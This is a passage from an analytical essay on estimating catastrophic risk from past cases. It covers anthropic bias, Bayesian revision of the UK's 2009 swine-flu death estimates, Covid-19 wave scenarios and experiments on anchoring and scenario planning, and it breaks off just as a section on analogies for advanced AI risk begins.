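Environmental change may affect how often new diseases appear. Marani and colleagues cited evidence that this rate has already risen. They estimated that if it tripled, an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 would occur about once in 127 years, compared with once in 400 at the recent rate. A planner who counted past pandemics would notice such a change only after several more had happened.

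### Catastrophes that leave no observers

No historical record can include an event that nobody would have survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of events that could end humanity.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an enormous volcanic eruption, like that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption and people survive on all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50. Of the 550 planets where people are left to study the past, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their record. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues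 concluded that we should place no confidence in past frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The effect is negligible for the pandemics that British and American planners prepare for. If people have a 99% chance of surviving to keep records, the same calculation gives an underestimate of about 1% at most. The effect matters for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, because people estimate how often these happen from traces on Earth, and a large enough event would have prevented humans from evolving.

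Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the bias disappears once people count their own survival as evidence. Survivors are less likely than average to have dangerous events in their past, as Ćirković and colleagues said. But people are also more likely to survive if dangerous events are rare, so their survival is evidence that these events are rare. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out.

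In the volcano example, suppose people are unsure whether the chance of an eruption is 50% or 5%, and they find no eruption in their past. An empty record has a probability of 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, so it favours the 5% estimate by a factor of 1.9. If they treat their survival as given, the factor shrinks to about 1.09, because nearly all surviving planets have an empty record in either case. But survival has a probability of 55% in the first case and 95.5% in the second, so it also favours the 5% estimate, by a factor of 1.74. Multiplying 1.74 by 1.09 gives the original 1.9.

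Thomas compared the situation to tossing a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, while a dog that sometimes barks at heads stays silent. Once the person tossing the coin has counted the heads, the dog's silence provides no further evidence about the coin. The comparison with extinction is disputed because a barking dog, unlike extinction, does not stop the person from existing. Thomas argued that this difference is irrelevant, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had other evidence.

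This is a good reply to the claim that an empty record is worthless, but it doesn't make a short record informative. A factor of 1.9 is weak evidence, and Thomas's claim that the observed frequency will be close to the true one applies to long records. Humanity has had very few chances to observe an event that might happen once in a million years.

### Limits that don't come from the record

Physical knowledge can sometimes bound an event that history can't. Astronomers can search for asteroids near Earth without relying on craters, and Ćirković and colleagues thought these searches were now more important for estimating the danger. Nobody could use Earth's history to estimate the risk that a black hole will destroy the planet, but astronomers know roughly how many stars and other massive objects are in our part of the galaxy, and can conclude that a collision is extremely unlikely. Neither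 estimate depends on anyone having survived an earlier collision.

The one certain limit on an epidemic's death toll is the number of people alive. That limit makes the average death toll in Cirillo and Taleb's analysis finite, but it is far too high to help decide how large a stockpile should be. Corral added that the average also depends on how the probability of larger death tolls declines near the limit, and no epidemic has come close enough to show how.

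Without a tighter limit, a fitted curve can give alarming results. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population now occurs at least once every 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine takes a year to arrive. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their data, killed about 0.57% of the world's population a year. A pandemic that killed half the population in a year would be almost 90 times as intense, and the estimate is right only if the same curve still holds at that intensity.

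Biology might provide a tighter limit if deadlier viruses always spread less well, but nobody has firmly established such a trade-off. The Department of Health and Social Care considered the bird flu virus H7N9, which had killed 39% of the more than 1,500 people known to have caught it in China by December 2017. The department thought this figure was too high because mild cases had gone unreported, and noted that no known pandemic had been so lethal. It settled on 10% for its more severe variation, but gave no biological reason why a pandemic virus could not kill 15% or 20% of the sick.

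The department also thought it highly unlikely that a pandemic worse than its reasonable worst case had ever happened without leaving a record. That may be true of influenza, but the record for infectious disease in general includes far worse. The department's worst case would kill 1.25% of the British population, while the Black Death killed about 35% of everyone alive, according to Cirillo and Taleb's figures.

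## Revising the scenarios as data arrive

Once an epidemic begins, planners can start to measure what they previously had to estimate from past epidemics. The first measurements are few and often biased, so planners must decide how much to trust them and when to abandon a historical analogue that no longer fits.

### Three analogues and one measurement

Planners can use Bayes' rule to shift weight between analogues as data arrive. They begin with a prior weight for each analogue, which is the probability they give it before seeing the data. They multiply it by the likelihood, meaning the probability of seeing these data if the analogue is right, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

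new weight = (prior weight × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior weight × likelihood over all the analogues).

Suppose that in spring 2009 planners expected the new influenza to be as lethal as that of 1918, 1957 or 1968, and gave each scenario a weight of one third. The case fatality ratios are 2% for 1918, which is SPI-M's estimate, and 0.15% for 1957 and 0.3% for 1968, which are the midpoints of SPI-M's ranges.

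The real ratio in England was far lower. Donaldson, Rutter and colleagues (2009), in *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza in England*, counted 138 deaths up to 8 November and estimated that 540,000 people had fallen ill, which gives 26 deaths per 100,000 cases. Their range is 11 to 66, mainly because the number of cases could have been anywhere from 240,000 to 1.1 million. In the table, that range is used as a 95% interval around 26, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

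| Analogue | Deaths per 100,000 cases | Weight before | Likelihood relative to 1957 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918-like | 2,000 | 33.3% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1968-like | 300 | 33.3% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1957-like | 150 | 33.3% | 1 | 99.9% |

The weighted average is now 150 deaths per 100,000 cases, nearly six times the measured figure of 26, and more data can't lower it. A ratio of 26 was not in the set of scenarios, so its prior weight was zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Other estimates for the past pandemics don't help. Donaldson and colleagues put both 1957 and 1968 at around 0.2%, or 200 deaths per 100,000 cases. With those figures, the data could not separate the two pandemics, and the lowest possible estimate would rise to 200.

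The 1957 analogue fits the data poorly, and its weight is 99.9% only because 1918 and 1968 fit even worse. If the true ratio were 150, the chance of measuring 26 or less would be under 1 in 10,000. Planners therefore need to check how well the best analogue fits the data, as well as how it compares with the others.

Planners can also reserve some probability for an outcome unlike any of the analogues. Suppose they give 33% to each past pandemic and the remaining 1% to "milder than all three", spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000. The same measurement raises that 1% to about 92%, and the estimate falls to about 38 deaths per 100,000. The drawback is that planners who reserve this probability will also respond more strongly to an inaccurate measurement.

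### From 65,000 deaths to 457

British officials had much worse data than this when they first had to judge severity. On 27 April 2009, the day of the first confirmed UK cases, Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, or 17%. According to Hine's timeline, by 30 April officials thought the outbreak would probably be less severe than that of 1918 but could be worse than those of 1957 and 1968. On 2 May, they noted that the British cases suggested a milder outbreak than that of 1968. SAGE, the government's emergency science group, first met on 5 May and found too little information to conclude that the illness would always be mild. On 19 May, SAGE thought the fatality rate was probably at the lower end of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%.

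That range includes the 1968 value of 0.3% but excludes the 1957 value of 0.15%. Planners who accepted it in May would have ruled out the mildest analogue, which was the closest to the actual ratio. Even the bottom of the range was nearly eight times the ratio that Donaldson and colleagues later measured.

On 29 June, SAGE urgently asked its modellers for new planning figures. The government published three sets, all for a reasonable worst case.

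| Published in 2009 | Share falling ill | Hospital admissions | Highest fatality ratio | Deaths | Deaths recorded around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 30% | 380,000 | 0.35% | 65,000 | about 30 |
| 3 September | 30% | 190,000 | 0.1% | 19,000 | 60 (21 August) |
| 22 October | 12% | 35,000 more | about 0.013% (implied) | 1,000 more | 137 (29 October) |

The July estimate of deaths comes from multiplying 19 million sick people by 0.35%. In September, officials gave a range of 3,000 to 19,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *H1N1 Flu Breaking News* (2009). The health management magazine HSJ noted that the attack rate stayed the same, so the whole reduction came from the lower fatality ratio.

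The October revision reduced the attack rate from 30% to 12%. That change alone would lower 19,000 deaths to 7,600, so the rest of the fall in deaths implies a much lower fatality ratio. The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners* (2009) attributes the changes to evidence from the first British wave and from the southern hemisphere's winter. It also reduces the share of people who might be off work at the peak from 12% to 5%. But admissions to critical care had quadrupled in four weeks, and the guidance warns services not to relax.

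The UK had recorded 457 deaths by 18 March 2010. The roughly 320 deaths after 29 October were about a third of the October limit, while the July limit was 142 times the final toll. If the ratio of 26 deaths per 100,000 people who fell ill held to the end, 457 deaths would mean about 1.8 million people fell ill, or 3% of the population. The July figures would then have been at least ten times too high for both spread and lethality, whereas PCAST had mainly overestimated lethality.

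The revisions also came too late for some decisions. The government signed its vaccine contracts on 26 June, three weeks before the first set of figures. The Department of Health had ordered 90 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline, and in April 2010 it agreed with the company to take just under 35 million of them.

### The missing mild cases

Hine traced the modellers' early difficulties to the lack of a denominator, meaning a reasonably accurate count of everyone infected. Many infected people had no symptoms, and many others already had some immunity to viruses of this type. Surveillance missed the infections without symptoms, which made it harder to recognise that the disease was mild.

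Most early studies divided deaths by laboratory-confirmed cases and got ratios of 0.1% to 0.9%, according to Donaldson and colleagues. *Fatal cases associated with pandemic influenza A (H1N1) reported in Greece* gives 149 deaths among 18,230 confirmed cases, or 0.82%, which is more than 30 times the English estimate. But Greece had 13 deaths per million people, less than twice the British rate, so most of the difference between the two ratios must come from how the countries counted cases.

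Officials knew about this bias. *Swine flu*, a 2009 British paper on the scientific issues, reports that just over 0.4% of confirmed cases worldwide had been fatal and warns that this was likely an overestimate. Officials could not easily correct it because they did not know how many cases were missing from the count.

Argentina's early figures probably made the H1N1 pandemic look more severe than it was because doctors sampled the sickest patients first, according to a later review described in *Mortality, Severe Acute Respiratory Infection, and Influenza-Like Illness Associated with Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09*. Early in the pandemic, only the United States had more deaths, and 18% of Argentine hospital patients with the virus died in June.

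Another bias makes a new disease look too mild. People die some time after they fall ill, so while an epidemic is growing, some recent cases will still end in death. In England, the median delay was 12 days. Donaldson and colleagues allowed for this by leaving out cases from the last two weeks. Leaving out one week would have given 22 deaths per 100,000 and leaving out four would have given 34, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the number of cases.

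The modelling improved after the first wave because the health service had found ways to estimate the uncounted cases. From 15 July, the Health Protection Agency combined GP visits for influenza-like illness with laboratory tests on a sample of patients, and added an allowance for sick people who never saw a doctor. A telephone and internet service that authorised antiviral drugs gave another count from 23 July. Once the wave had passed, modellers could also compare a complete rise and fall in cases with the deaths that followed. On 3 November, they told SAGE that many more of the summer cases had been mild than they had thought, so many people were now immune and the published worst-case scenarios looked increasingly unlikely.

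Health officials can sometimes estimate the missing cases sooner. New York had an intense early outbreak, and *Case Fatality Rates Based on Population Estimates of Influenza-Like Illness* (Hadler, Konty and colleagues, 2010) used two telephone surveys of about 1,000 households each, carried out there in May and June 2009. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the household had had a fever with a cough or sore throat. The surveys therefore counted people with other infections, but also people who never saw a doctor. Some of Hine's interviewees wanted blood tests on a large sample of the British population, including people who had not been ill. She recommended more work on such methods, partly because earlier evidence could reduce spending on precautions.

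### Why the worst case stayed in public

Donaldson, England's Chief Medical Officer, had presented the figure of 65,000 at a press briefing on 16 July. In the *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2011), an MP found it worrying that Donaldson had used a figure in which "he clearly had no confidence".

The figure was still useful to planners. When the Home Office surveyed the English and Welsh regions in May, it found gaps in their plans for 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, and some areas were worried about managing even 55,000. By August, every region had a plan for 65,000. A forecast of a few hundred deaths would not have given them that target. According to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee agreed that the worst case had helped the NHS and other responders, but blamed sensationalised reporting on the way the government communicated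 the figure.

This explains why the government needed a worst case, but not why it was the only scenario the public heard. SAGE and ministers discussed the caveats, but Hine found that nobody seemed to have argued persuasively for alternative scenarios, even though some key people doubted the planning assumptions. Each revision replaced the worst case with a lower one, so the modellers' accurate forecasts for the second wave never appeared beside the worst case.

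Some interviewees thought SAGE relied too much on modellers and too little on the public health specialists who dealt with patients. Those specialists were arguably better placed to judge how dangerous the virus was. The observation on 2 May that British cases looked milder than those in 1968 supports this view. Ten weeks later, the upper fatality ratio in the planning figures was still about as high as in 1968. But officials could not have known in May that the early cases were typical, and they were right to allow for the virus becoming more dangerous.

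### Influenza as a model for Covid-19

In April 2020, the evidence on Covid-19 was good enough to rule out SARS as a guide but too thin to show how the pandemic would develop. In *The Future of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (CIDRAP, 2020), Moore, Lipsitch, Barry and Osterholm judged that SARS and MERS spread too differently from Covid-19 to be useful models and chose pandemic influenza instead.

They gave reasons for the choice and listed the differences, much as Neustadt and May had recommended. Both Covid-19 and pandemic influenza spread through the air, can pass from people without symptoms, and reach populations with little or no immunity. But Covid-19 had an average incubation period of five days, compared with two for influenza, and probably caused more infections without symptoms. Early in the Chinese outbreak, each infected person infected 2 to 2.5 others on average, while the median estimates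 for the last four influenza pandemics ranged from 1.46 to 1.8.

Seven of the eight influenza pandemics since the early 1700s had an early peak that faded within months and a second substantial peak about six months after the first. Moore and colleagues used this history to describe three possible courses for Covid-19.

| Scenario after spring 2020 | Influenza precedents they named | What happened in the United States |
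|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated smaller waves, fading during 2021 | None | Waves kept coming, but the next winter's was larger than the spring's |
| 2. A larger wave in autumn or winter, then smaller ones in 2021 | 1918, 1957 and 2009 | A good match until Omicron arrived at the end of 2021 |
| 3. A "slow burn" without clear waves | None | The waves were distinct |

Scenario 1 correctly included repeated waves but got their size wrong. KQED's *Three potential futures for the coronavirus and us* describes curves in which the later waves are less than half as high as the first. The winter wave of 2020–21 was much deadlier than the spring wave.

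Scenario 2, which Moore and colleagues recommended that states plan for, matched events best. A state that followed their advice would have expected a dangerous winter and decided in advance when to bring restrictions back. The Delta wave in 2021 was smaller than the previous winter's, as in the scenario. But Omicron then produced far more recorded cases than any earlier wave, at a time when planners relying on the influenza pattern would have expected the pandemic to be fading.

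Moore and colleagues also used recent influenza pandemics to estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic would likely last 18 to 24 months. Omicron reached its US peak in January 2022, about 21 months after they wrote. The US public health emergency lasted until 11 May 2023 (Hoyt 2023, *The lessons of the war on COVID mustn't be forgotten*). Ending an emergency is an administrative decision, so the date doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But Caruso (2022), in *COVID-19's lessons for future pandemics*, reported that the virus was still changing in November 2022 and quoted a Harvard doctor who said that "nobody knows what's coming next".

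Variants matter because they change how immunity ends a pandemic. If each infected person infects R others when nobody is immune, an epidemic starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. If R is 2.5, that share is 60%, the lower end of Moore and colleagues' 60–70% range. In April 2020 only 5–15% of Americans had probably had the virus, according to the University of Minnesota, so the pandemic was far from over.

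A variant that spreads 50% more easily raises R to 3.75 and the share of people who must be immune to 73%. A variant that can infect people who have recovered has a larger effect. If past infection prevents only half of reinfections, a population where everyone has recovered is as well protected as one where 50% are fully immune, which is below the original threshold. Infections can then keep returning in large waves, although these may kill fewer people if some protection against severe illness remains.

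Moore and colleagues warned that immunity might last only a few months, but they did not discuss new variants, and none of their scenarios had later waves growing larger as immunity failed. Influenza viruses also mutate, and the British guidance of October 2009 warned that swine flu might become more aggressive, though the virus had been very stable until then. Nobody could sequence viruses in 1918 or 1957, and the wave patterns alone would not have shown whether variants helped cause the later waves of those pandemics.

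### When to drop an analogue

Planners should drop an analogue when reliable data fall outside its range. They can judge reliability by calculating how wrong the count would have to be for the analogue still to fit. Mexico's early case fatality ratio of 17% was far above even that of 1918. But if the true ratio was 0.3%, as in 1968, the 149 deaths would have come from about 50,000 cases, 57 times the number reported. An undercount that large was quite possible for a new respiratory virus in a large country that had tested few people, so the Mexican figures were a poor reason to discard the past pandemics as analogues.

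The English data from November pass the same test. At the 1957 ratio of 0.15%, the 138 deaths would imply only 92,000 cases, less than half the lowest estimate. By then planners had good reason to base severity on the measured ratio instead of any of the three analogues. They could still use past pandemics for timing, because swine flu returned in the autumn, as several earlier pandemics had.

An analogue can also fail because the new event has a mechanism that the past event lacked, and planners may be able to see this before the data fall outside the analogue's range. In February 2021, the American epidemic still looked like Scenario 2, but a more transmissible variant, B.1.1.7, had begun to spread, and the scenario did not include one. On 23 February, CIDRAP published a paper on whether the United States should change how it used its vaccines before a B.1.1.7 surge. Osterholm, Lipsitch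 and Moore helped write it, less than ten months after their influenza scenarios. The spring wave was far smaller than the winter one, so giving up the analogue did not make the new forecast accurate, but it let them ask a question about vaccines that they could not have raised using the influenza scenarios.

Planners can base scenarios on mechanisms from the start. CSIS's *Which Covid-19 future will we choose* distinguishes possible futures by how long immunity lasts and whether the virus is seasonal. If immunity is very brief, people can soon catch the disease again, regardless of what happened after the 1918 flu. When planners learn that people are being reinfected, they can change only the assumption about immunity and keep the rest of the scenario. They still have to think of the mechanisms first, and with a new virus they may not know which ones matter until a wave has begun.

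## Anchoring on a few cases in experiments

Planners can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to move an estimate from a past case when new data arrive. Most people don't do this calculation, and in experiments their estimates stay too close to the first figure or case they considered, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among people whose wheel stopped at 65. The medians differed by 20 points, over a third of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary starting numbers. Paying people for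 accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also produce the starting number themselves. In another test, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards from there, but not by enough. A planner who scales up the deaths from the 1918 flu pandemic and then allows for antibiotics does something similar, and might reach a different figure by starting from the 1957 pandemic.

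Anchoring may also explain why people give ranges that are too narrow. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people chose limits that they expected to contain the true value 98% of the time, but about 30% of the true values fell outside them. People naturally set a limit by starting from their best estimate and moving outwards, and they stop too soon. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, which presents papers from 2023 and 2024, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues still list both insufficient adjustment and narrow ranges among the weaknesses of human forecasters.

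### Anchoring, availability and good evidence

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe a test in which people heard a list of well-known men and women and wrongly thought it contained more of whichever sex had the more famous names. Availability affects which past pandemic a planner thinks of, while anchoring affects how far the planner then adjusts the estimate from it. Someone might think of 1918 first because it is the most famous pandemic, and then lower its death toll too little to account for modern medicine. A longer list of pandemics would help with the first error but not necessarily the second.

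A strong resemblance can also make people forget how rare something is. Tversky and Kahneman told some participants that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Without further information, people used these numbers correctly. But when they read a short description of one member of the group, both sets of participants gave nearly the same probability that he was an engineer, even when the description gave no clue to his profession. The 1976 alarm over a flu virus that resembled the 1918 one may have been a similar mistake.

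Staying close to a past case can be reasonable. Suppose past pandemics suggest that 0.2% of the sick will die, and the first data from a new one suggest 0.02%. If planners trust both equally, they should average the two on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 0.06%. That is three times the measured figure but shows no bias. An estimate of 0.15% would give the past pandemics seven-eighths of the weight. From that estimate alone, an outsider could not tell whether the planners had anchored on the past or had good reasons to distrust the early data, as British officials did in 2009.

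Experimenters can separate anchoring from reasonable use of evidence by using cues that carry no information. The wheel-of-fortune experiment did this with an irrelevant number, which people saw before estimating a percentage. In Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), incidental cues to a familiar past crisis changed what people recommended for a new one. The cues were not evidence about which policy would work, so reasonable use of evidence cannot explain the change. This task is closer to what planners do than guessing a percentage, since the cues affected which past event people reasoned from. The experiment does not show how much people overweight a past case that really is similar.

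### One remembered case or several

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view and thought it made forecasts too optimistic because people anchored their predictions on plans and scenarios. Someone taking the outside view starts instead from a reference class, such as the results of all similar projects.

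Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class performed better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. One possible reason is that investors remember unusual deals, and another is that any single deal has peculiarities that an average smooths out. Averaging solves only the second problem, because ten deals that an investor remembers for their success are still a poor guide to the next one.

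*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices of what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide, and found that experts who relied on unaided judgement did little better than novices. The experts were also no more accurate when they felt more confident. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, they were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt most confident about and in 41% of the 35 they felt less sure of. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in samples this small, so the figures don't show that confident experts are worse.

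People often use analogies when they forecast, but without any system. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a more systematic procedure. Experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each is to the new situation, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested the procedure on eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, and those who used structured analogies were right 46%. The share of wrong forecasts fell from 68% to 54%, or by about a fifth. For comparison, INFORMS reports that simulated interaction, a type of role playing, reduced error by 47% in an earlier study by Green.

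Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts probably knew more about such conflicts to begin with, so a second analogy might not have helped the others as much. The forecasts also covered only eight conflicts, and if several experts make the same mistake about one of them, their wrong forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

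### What best-case and worst-case scenarios do

Many organisations write several scenarios partly to stop people from trusting any single forecast too much. *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) tested this on 186 people. Each read no scenarios, one or two, then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

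Other experiments had the opposite result. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, noticed that in earlier research, confidence rose when researchers supplied the scenarios and fell when people had to write their own. The studies also differed in other ways, so this pattern only suggests that the source of the scenarios affects confidence. But it matters for pandemic planning, because hospitals and local councils usually receive their scenarios from a national body.

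People who write a scenario may still ignore it when they make a prediction. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 78 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for finishing an assignment. The students then predicted when they would actually finish, and those who had written a worst case predicted about the same date as the rest. No student expected to miss the deadline, but 20% of those the researchers could follow up did. Both the students and outside raters found the worst cases less plausible than the other scenarios, which may be why the students ignored them.

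In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long somebody else's work would take. Forecasting a virus is probably more like predicting somebody else's work than predicting one's own. If so, planners are most likely to dismiss a worst case when it concerns their own agency's work, such as how quickly the agency can deliver antivirals.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, measured accuracy as well as confidence. They showed 68 business students on a forecasting course charts of 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, gave the probability that it would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. Two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for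 one group and strongly for the other.

The researchers had generated the demand figures, which varied randomly around 125 units. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the others. The researchers could therefore calculate how wrong each student was, and what standard deviation each student's stated probability implied.

| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
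|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the forecast, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Implied standard deviation, steadier products (true value 12.5) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Implied standard deviation, more variable products (true value 25) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected total sales, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The scenarios made forecasts about 40% less accurate and led to worse production decisions, without making students significantly more aware of how much demand could vary. For students without scenarios, the implied standard deviations correspond to being about 80% sure of the forecast for a steadier product and 75% sure for a more variable one. Even a perfect forecast would have been within 5% of demand only 38% and 20% of the time, respectively. Students who read the scenarios still rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

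Goodwin and colleagues traced the larger errors to how students reacted to the latest week on the chart. Demand was random, so a high final week was no reason to expect another. For the steadier products, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.06 units for every unit by which the last week exceeded the average, roughly as if they expected that week to repeat. Students with scenarios raised theirs by 1.52 units, as if demand would keep rising. They probably believed whichever scenario agreed with the last week and disregarded the other. A health department given a mild and a severe scenario just after a mild pandemic could make the same mistake, though demand for phones is a distant comparison.

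In a related experiment, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst- and best-case scenarios* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index if a given scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and were more confident in them, even though the other scenario should not have affected their answers. Planners who ask experts for a worst-case death toll may therefore get a higher figure if they describe the best case first.

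Results are mixed on whether being given a range widens people's own ranges. MBA students in a 1993 experiment by Paul Schoemaker widened theirs after using scenarios, but the experiment had no control group. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, the number and type of scenarios affected people's ranges but did not reduce their confidence. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayım and Gönül, 2013), people received a best case, a worst case, both or neither, and the scenarios raised their confidence in forecasts they expressed as ranges. Together with the unchanged standard deviations in the table, these are poor results for a method meant to make people take uncertainty seriously. A planner who publishes a range can't assume that readers will plan for all of it.

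### From students to planning committees

Most of these participants were students, with little to lose from a bad forecast. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) instead tested scenarios in workshops at three US transport planning agencies, which were deciding on investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included chief executives, transport managers and government planners, and they knew that the agency would use their advice.

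The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. After a morning working on their scenario, experts became more favourable to investments that would be useful in it and less favourable to those that would not. Their view of a port or a railway line therefore depended partly on which scenario they were given. Some of this change was probably learning, because a scenario can reveal a use for a railway that nobody had considered. But the random assignment gave experts no reason to think their scenario more likely than the others.

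In the afternoon, the experts heard about all the scenarios. At one agency, their average confidence on a scale up to 1 was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 afterwards, although 70% of individual judgements had changed. Confidence also stayed about the same at another agency, while the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. Phadnis and colleagues also found that experts preferred more flexible investments after using several scenarios. An experiment that measured only confidence or accuracy would miss this benefit. However, the study had no group without scenarios, so a day of discussion with other experts might have had some of the same effects.

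Higher stakes alone are unlikely to eliminate anchoring, since payment for accuracy made no difference in the wheel of fortune experiment. But planners have months to work, with records and models, while the students who multiplied numbers had five seconds. The size of the effects in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in a government's estimated death toll. The direction of the error is more likely to be the same, because planners also start from a figure and adjust it.

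A committee can correct anchoring if its members start from different cases, but averaging their views doesn't help if they all start from the same one. The medians of 25 and 45 in the wheel experiment were each taken over a whole group, and adding more people who had seen the same number as their group would not have brought the medians together. In Green and Armstrong's study, collaboration between experts did not improve their forecasts. The committee that discussed the Fort Dix virus in 1976 never compared its members' private odds, so it could not have found out whether they differed.

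Choosing better forecasters may improve forecasts more than enlarging the group. Fildes and colleagues mention a comparison in which small, elite crowds forecast better than larger ones. They also point out that their collection of 21 papers lacks work on combining scenarios with forecasts, which pandemic planners have to do.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use more cases, and most of the gain comes from the first few. If similar cases vary randomly around an average, someone who predicts the next case from a single past one will typically be wrong by 1.41 standard deviations. Averaging four cases reduces this error to 1.12 standard deviations, and averaging ten reduces it to 1.05. The error stays above 1 standard deviation however many cases are used, because the next case will vary too. For pandemics, planners would have to apply this method to the logarithms of the death tolls,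 because the tolls are so skewed.

Pandemic planners, unlike private-equity investors with their many past deals, soon run out of close analogues and have to add distant ones. *The Outside View’s Domain*, an online essay, mocks the use of analogues that are too distant. In its dialogue, Plato argues that life and death must come from each other because sleeping and waking do, and accuses his opponent of listing differences only to avoid the obvious generalisation.

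Rating each case for similarity lets planners keep dissimilar cases without giving them equal weight, but one severe case can still dominate the average. Suppose a planner uses US death tolls scaled to the 2009 population and rates 1957 and 1968 at 8 out of 10 for similarity, 2009 at 3 and 1918 at 1. The weighted average is about 173,000 deaths, and more than half of it comes from 1918, the case the planner considered least similar. Raising the rating for 1918 from 1 to 2 increases the average to 260,000. The weighted median is 52,200 with either rating. Green and Armstrong's forecasters did not have this problem because they had to choose between possible decisions instead of estimating a quantity.

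Planners can also ask experts how likely an outcome is to pass a given limit, instead of asking them to set the limit. For example, they could ask how likely a pandemic is to kill more than 100,000 people. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to set limits that the true value had a 10% chance of passing, and the true value passed them 24% of the time. They showed the same limits to a second group and asked for the odds. The second group's answers implied an average chance of 34%, when the true figure was 26%, so they were closer and erred on the side of caution. This method works less well if the question includes the experts' own best estimate. Goodwin's students gave probabilities for a fixed range centred on their own forecast, and they were far too confident.

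In a dissertation, Haran tested a fuller version that had people judge the likelihood of values across the whole range of possible outcomes. This improved the ranges they gave afterwards if the values they first thought of were all similar, but had no effect if those values were already varied. The exercise should therefore help most when planners can think only of pandemics that resemble each other, such as those of 1957 and 1968.

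Experts can also write down an estimate before they see the cases. Phadnis and colleagues collected recommendations several days before each workshop, so they could tell that most judgements had changed while average confidence had not. All their experts did this, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduces anchoring, but recording estimates first does make later changes visible. If every member of a pandemic committee raises an estimate after seeing the figures for 1918, and nobody has learned anything new about the virus, the chair has a reason to ask why. An estimate written in private may be anchored on the first case the expert thought of, but different experts are more likely to start from different cases.

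## The past cases used for advanced AI

No catastrophe caused by advanced AI has happened yet, so people use past cases from other fields to estimate how bad one could be. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, mentions comparisons with fire, climate change, the human brain and first contact with aliens, as well as the more common ones with nuclear power, aviation and the internet. Depending on the comparison, a reader could expect anything from temporary unemployment to human extinction.

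### Four technologies and their worst outcomes

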